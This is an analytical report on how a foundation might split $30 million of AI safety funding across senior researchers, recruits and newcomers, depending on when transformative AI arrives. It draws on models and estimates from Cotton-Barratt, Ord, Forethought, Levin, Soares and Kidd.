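Here v is the value of the extra work, p is the probability of each arrival, n is how relevant today's work will still be when people need it, and r is the total work done by then. The last ratio is inverted because of diminishing returns. Nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten, so Cotton-Barratt assumes that each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. An extra year of work then raises that chance ten times as much when the total is 100 years as when it is 1,000.

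He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. By their median estimates, an early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as a late one, work on it was 1.5 times as relevant, and the late problem would receive ten times as much total work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work aimed at an early arrival was about three times as valuable as work aimed at a late one. But the guesses for the last ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, and at 1.4 work aimed at a late arrival is more valuable.

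Cotton-Barratt used "soon" to mean within twenty years of 2015. That period covers most of the dates the trustees are considering, so they need new numbers. Suppose people have done 3,000 staff-years of technical safety work so far and will do 800 in the coming year, and that this rate grows by 10% a year. The total would be about 4,700 by the end of 2028 and 28,000 by the end of 2041. An extra staff-year would be worth six times as much in the 2028 case as in the 2041 case. If AI systems do a growing share of the research, the 2041 total and the ratio will both be higher.

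Cotton-Barratt's second model gives the opposite answer. It covers work that attracts more work, on the assumption that raising the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher as the field grows. A 1% increase then adds the same chance of success at any date, so crowding no longer makes work on the late problem less valuable. With his colleagues' estimates, work on the late problem was about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one.

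Computing power for a working researcher fits the first model, while training fits the second because some trainees go on to train others. But the second model assumes that growth begins immediately, and a graduate may need five years before she can supervise anyone well. The model therefore doesn't support training people for an arrival date two years away.

### Training cannot be postponed and then hurried

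Delaney is right that experiments can be switched later, since a researcher can drop a project meant for 2028 and begin a longer one within a month. But suppose the trustees pay only for quick work until December 2029, see no transformative AI, and then start training newcomers, who take five years to become senior. If transformative AI arrives in December 2036, each will have been senior since December 2034 and done two years of senior work, instead of the five they would have done if they had started training in December 2026.

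The trustees could try to catch up by training two and a half times as many people in 2029, but they would need two and a half times as many mentors at once. If AI arrived in late 2034, no number of trainees would be enough.

Both arguments are reasons to spend now, because nobody can make up the early work later or train researchers much faster. Computing is the easiest purchase to postpone, but money saved for it is useless if transformative AI arrives before it is spent.

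### Ord's case for a wide range of dates

Ord thinks the trustees should not settle on either an early or a late date, because well-informed people disagree too much. To be confident of a narrow range, a forecaster has to assume that equally capable people see the matter less clearly, and that assumption will be wrong about half the time. Forecasters also change their minds. Between 2023 and March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecast later and Ege Erdil moved his earlier.

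Ord warns against picking whichever credible date is most convenient, as he expects government ministers to do. He also warns against waiting for the date to become clear, because it probably won't until it is too late for anything but blunt emergency measures. In a July interview with Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he compared the problem to living near a volcano that might erupt in one year or in ten. The town needs an evacuation plan now, and it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava.

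Ord's own example of a slow project is a book. For years he thought there was no time to write another after *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because people need about five years to plan, write, publish and read a book. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. In the interview he acknowledged that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value.

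A project that keeps 80% of its value is still the best choice if it was originally at least 1.25 times as good as the best quick alternative. If it keeps only half, it must have been at least twice as good. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He offers no data on how much people's options differ in value, and the gap may be smaller for a student choosing between two similar jobs.

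He adds the caveat that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which gives direct work an extra multiplier today. In some cases, this matters more than the risk of finishing too late. If the multiplier were three, a slow project that keeps 80% of its value would have to start out 3.75 times as good as a quick one to match it, and one that keeps half would have to start out six times as good.

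Comparing training to a book also makes training look slightly better than it should. Thousands of people can read a book in the year it comes out, but a graduate who becomes senior after five years has only just begun the work she trained for.

### Where an effort does most good

Neglect is one part of leverage, which is how much good an effort does if AI arrives at a given time. Forethought compared leverage in three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

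If transformative AI arrived in 2027, one of today's leading American companies would probably build it first, progress would then be very fast, and governments would have barely adapted. If it arrived in 2035, AI would have been spreading through the economy for a decade, those companies might have lost their lead, and institutions would probably have more time to react. If it arrived in 2045, China would be about as likely as the United States to be ahead. Today's safety researchers would understand the problem better by then, but might have little influence over whoever was building the AI.

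Forethought assesses work against AI takeover by multiplying the reduction in risk by the value of a future in which humanity avoids takeover. It concludes that this work has the most leverage if transformative AI is two to ten years away. Within that range, experienced people who can start now have the most leverage if AI arrives early, and funders have the most if it arrives late.

The 2035 scenario's advantage comes from the second factor. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, who wrote the note, each estimated that factor by multiplying four probabilities, all conditional on no takeover.

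| Probability (Taylor, MacAskill) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group seizes nearly all power | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough of the people in power have good values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| They reflect well and bargain well with others | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
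| **Product** | **0.21, 0.044** | **0.27, 0.068** | **0.16, 0.042** |

Taylor's note gives 0.14 as the product of her four figures for 2045, but they multiply to 0.16, so the gap between 2035 and 2045 is smaller than the note reports.

Most of the difference between 2027 and 2035 comes from the third and fourth rows. Moving from 2027 to 2035 raises those two probabilities by 10 to 22% in relative terms, but raises the chance of avoiding a seizure of power by only 5 to 8%. The note describes several of these numbers as guesses, and its authors say that on a different day they might have found the 2027 scenario more valuable.

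There is no estimate of the other factor, how much a given person could reduce the risk on each date. Experienced researchers may be able to reduce it more in 2027, because they know the current companies and methods, and the difference may be large enough to outweigh the 2035 scenario's advantage of 30 to 50%. A longer wait, however, lets the field grow. Forethought assumes growth of 10 to 25% a year, which over eight years would multiply the field's resources by between two and six. According to *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, that range comes from the past growth of effective altruism, a different and broader community. By Cotton-Barratt's reasoning, faster growth would also make each additional person less valuable in 2035.

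The advice to funders depends on how much money they have. Forethought worries that nobody could spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, and thinks that by 2035 a funder might be able to hire thousands of AI systems to do research under safe human control. A foundation with $30 million doesn't have that problem, because existing teams could use all of its money in 2027. Its position is closer to an experienced researcher's than to that of Anthropic's shareholders.

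A worked example in Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* shows how much a decision can depend on leverage. Trevor Levin of Coefficient Giving imagines someone considering a master's degree that takes all of 2027 and 2028, makes them 40% more effective afterwards, and stops mattering after 2036. He starts with Ryan Greenblatt's rough breakdown of when the important decisions about AI will happen.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
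|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Without the weighting, the student gives up 15 points of influence and gains 18 (40% of 45), so the degree is worth taking. With the weighting, the student gives up 44 points and gains about 17, so the degree is not worth taking.

Levin says the weights could be completely wrong because he adapted them from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question. But the degree is the worse choice if work before 2029 counts for more than 1.2 times as much as work in the following eight years. If the weight of three covers only how much risk people can reduce, Forethought's estimates would lower it to between 2 and 2.3, still well above 1.2.

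Training an alignment researcher fares better here than the degree does, because her skills should still matter after 2036. Decisions after 2032, when the graduate would be senior on the typical path, make up 60% of the total before weighting by leverage and 32% afterwards. The weighting therefore roughly halves the case for training her but doesn't remove it.

### What extra years provide besides more people

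If AI arrives late, the field also has more time to find out that it was working on the wrong thing. Ord wrote about this in 2014 for the Global Priorities Project and called it course setting. Changing direction early helps more because everyone who joins afterwards starts in the better direction. A foundation that trains fifty people in an agenda and learns in 2030 that it was mistaken has lost much more than it would have by paying for a year of hard criticism in 2027.

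He argues similarly that education is useful for longer if it comes early, and that an hour spent bringing people into a field might lead to a hundred hours of later work. But he warns that a movement that grows as fast as it can may lose its values or collapse. In alignment, growing too fast is more likely to produce a large group of junior researchers whose mentors were too busy to correct them.

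General abilities and resources also keep their value better than specific research because people can apply them to whatever proves important, and this affects what a training programme should teach. In "Broad Timelines", Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years before 2026. If the leading systems of 2041 work quite differently, a newcomer who has learned to design a fair test of a claim could still use that skill, but detailed knowledge of one company's current model would help them little.

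Extra years also help with research that has to be done in sequence. The share of alignment research that is sequential affects how much additional researchers can help.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment non-profit, suspects that most alignment research has to be done in sequence and can't be split among leaders working in parallel. In his experience, a newcomer with enough vision to lead starts a new research direction instead of speeding up someone else's programme. Assistants and colleagues might double a leader's pace, but he has tried and failed to get several leaders to speed up the same line of work. In his deliberately crude example, every approach would succeed after thirty years of study, so adding more leaders would not bring the first success any closer.

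Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from much the same observation. He argues that if time is short and nobody knows which approach will work, the field should pursue many approaches that would fail for different reasons. He thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of research leads, and notes that MIRI hired five people at once when one promising lead joined, despite a long hiring freeze.

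They mainly disagree about how much research agendas differ in how long they take. Suppose each agenda has an independent 5% chance of succeeding before transformative AI arrives. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 40% with ten agendas and 64% with twenty. But if every agenda needs thirty years, none can succeed by the dates the trustees care about, and doubling the number doesn't help. Adding agendas also helps less if they share a mistaken assumption, because they would then fail together.

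Soares is describing attempts to solve the whole problem. Much of today's work is more modest, and teams do seem to build on each other's results, because one team's tool for examining a model can save another team months. Kidd's case for more people is stronger for that work. Soares may well be right about the deepest questions, and if so, the starting date matters a great deal. A thirty-year agenda that began now and went twice as fast with good support would finish at the end of 2041.

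### What to do at each date

The table sets out what four kinds of people should do if they knew transformative AI would arrive in about two, five or fifteen years.

| | 2 years (end of 2028) | 5 years (end of 2031) | 15 years (end of 2041) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Support existing teams and spend nearly everything in 2027 | Add recruits and people close to senior | Pay for more mentors, then for many newcomers |
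| Training programme | Admit only people who can help a team at once | Offer fewer places, each lasting about a year | Train mentors first, then expand |
| Student | Join a team that needs help now | Work for a manager with time to teach | Consider a doctorate with an alignment supervisor |
| Established scientist | Work with an alignment team on a question that fits existing skills | Move now | Move now and build a group |

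The scientist's decision depends least on the arrival date. By the earlier estimates of lead time, if transformative AI arrives in two years, a machine-learning researcher who starts now gets three months of senior work and a physicist gets none. If it arrives in five years, the machine-learning researcher gets 3.25 years and the physicist gets 2.5. If it arrives in fifteen, the difference between them hardly matters. A scientist who already wants to move into alignment should therefore do so if AI is more than about three years away, and can begin with a joint project that would be worthwhile even if AI came sooner.

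The student's decision changes most. Kidd suggests a way to make it in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*. The student writes down her probabilities for arrival in 2027, 2032 and 2042, and the plan she would follow if she were certain of each date. Then she estimates how much good each plan would do, multiplies that by the probability of its date, and follows the plan with the highest score (the "argmax").

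This is a good way to notice that a plan only makes sense in one scenario, but it scores each plan on a single date. Suppose the student gives the three dates probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. A doctorate, her best plan for 2042, would be worth 0, 2 and 10 points on the three dates. A job with a good manager, her best plan for 2032, would be worth 1, 6 and 9. Kidd's method gives the doctorate 4 points (40% of 10) and the job 1.8 (30% of 6). If she counts every date, the doctorate gets 4.6 and the job 5.7, so the job is the better choice.

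One commenter on the post raised a different objection, that someone who plans as if the date were certain will not gather evidence about the date or about what they are good at, and so will have little new evidence when they reconsider. A job or fellowship that lets a student test herself in the first few months is useful for that reason alone.

Training programmes can't change plans as easily as a student can, because they promise places months ahead and depend on mentors who have other work. But they could still make some changes that would help whenever transformative AI arrives. Longer placements for the most promising fellows would bring some people to senior level by 2029 and train future mentors. Programmes could also ask fellows to do research that an existing team needs, so that their work is useful even if transformative AI arrives before they finish training.

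For the funder, the most reliable choice is to help people who are already one or two years from being senior. Most of their training is done, and they will be ready in time unless transformative AI arrives on one of the earliest dates. Freeing existing leaders from fundraising also helps, whatever the arrival date. Opening a new programme for beginners only makes sense if the late date is right, because the programme itself takes years to become good.

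The table below shows one reasonable way to divide the foundation's $30 million. The amounts are judgements, and the last column averages the other three for trustees who consider the three dates equally likely.

| Use | 2 years | 5 years | 15 years | Uncertain date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing senior researchers | $21 million | $12 million | $6 million | $13 million |
| People one or two years from senior | $6 million | $7 million | $5 million | $6 million |
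| Recruits from other fields | $3 million | $8 million | $7 million | $6 million |
| Newcomers and their mentors | $0 | $3 million | $12 million | $5 million |

Averaging is only a rule of thumb, but diminishing returns make it a decent one. Trustees who accept Levin's weights would move several million dollars from the bottom row to the top row. The $5 million for newcomers would pay for about 37 fellowship places with a six-month extension. If one in four fellows becomes a senior researcher, that would produce about nine. Those nine would still need supervision after the fellowship, so part of the money should go to mentors.

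A single foundation also doesn't need to cover every possible date. In the interview, Ord preferred that people specialise, so that somebody is working on each plausible period. In his view, those who can achieve something now should keep doing it, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't give it up just because AI might arrive first. *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (2026), a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, gives similar advice to individuals, because a new graduate and a senior official can influence very different things in the next two years.

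Fear of regret can make people give too much weight to an early arrival, or too little. Ord thinks people avoid slow projects because they imagine feeling foolish if AI makes years of effort obsolete. Cotton-Barratt worried in 2015 that people would avoid preparing for an early arrival because they would look silly if it didn't happen. A decision can be right even if it turns out badly, and the trustees should expect to spend part of their $30 million preparing for an arrival date that proves wrong.

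### What should change the mix

Two years without transformative AI would be only limited evidence that it will arrive late. Ord divides Kokotajlo's March forecast by American presidential terms, with a 28% chance of AI that matches top experts before January 2029, 35% in the following four years, 13% in the four after that, and 24% later. If such AI had not arrived by January 2029, the same forecast would imply a 49% chance that it would arrive in the next four years. Trustees who accepted the forecast should not then move most of their money into five-year training. If it had still not arrived by January 2033, the chance for the next four years would fall to 35%, and slower plans would look better.

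The abilities of AI systems in 2029 will be better evidence of how near transformative AI is than the date itself. If the systems still can't choose good problems or recognise their own mistakes, the trustees should put more into training, both because transformative AI is probably further off and because people with judgement will be in demand for longer.

Better data on how long training takes could matter just as much. If several fellowships traced everyone who took part in 2023 and found that many were leading teams within three years, funding newcomers would be a reasonable way to prepare for transformative AI arriving in five years. If hardly anyone was leading a team after five years, the trustees should reserve that money for people who are nearly ready to lead.

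They should also watch what other funders do. If the new donors from Anthropic mostly support established teams from 2027, an extra million for those teams will achieve less, and the foundation could put more of its money into mentors and training. If those donors pay for very large fellowship programmes instead, supervision will be scarcer and need the funding more.

Nobody seems to have measured how the field's effort is spread across possible arrival dates. Ord suspects that people working on AI risk are betting on an early arrival, not just hedging against it. Levin, in Multiplier, isn't sure that the field's allocation is far from what his weighted figures imply. The foundation could help settle this fairly cheaply by asking each of the field's 70 or so organisations when it expects its main projects to produce results. If most of the answers fell before 2030, the next grant should probably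 go to training.
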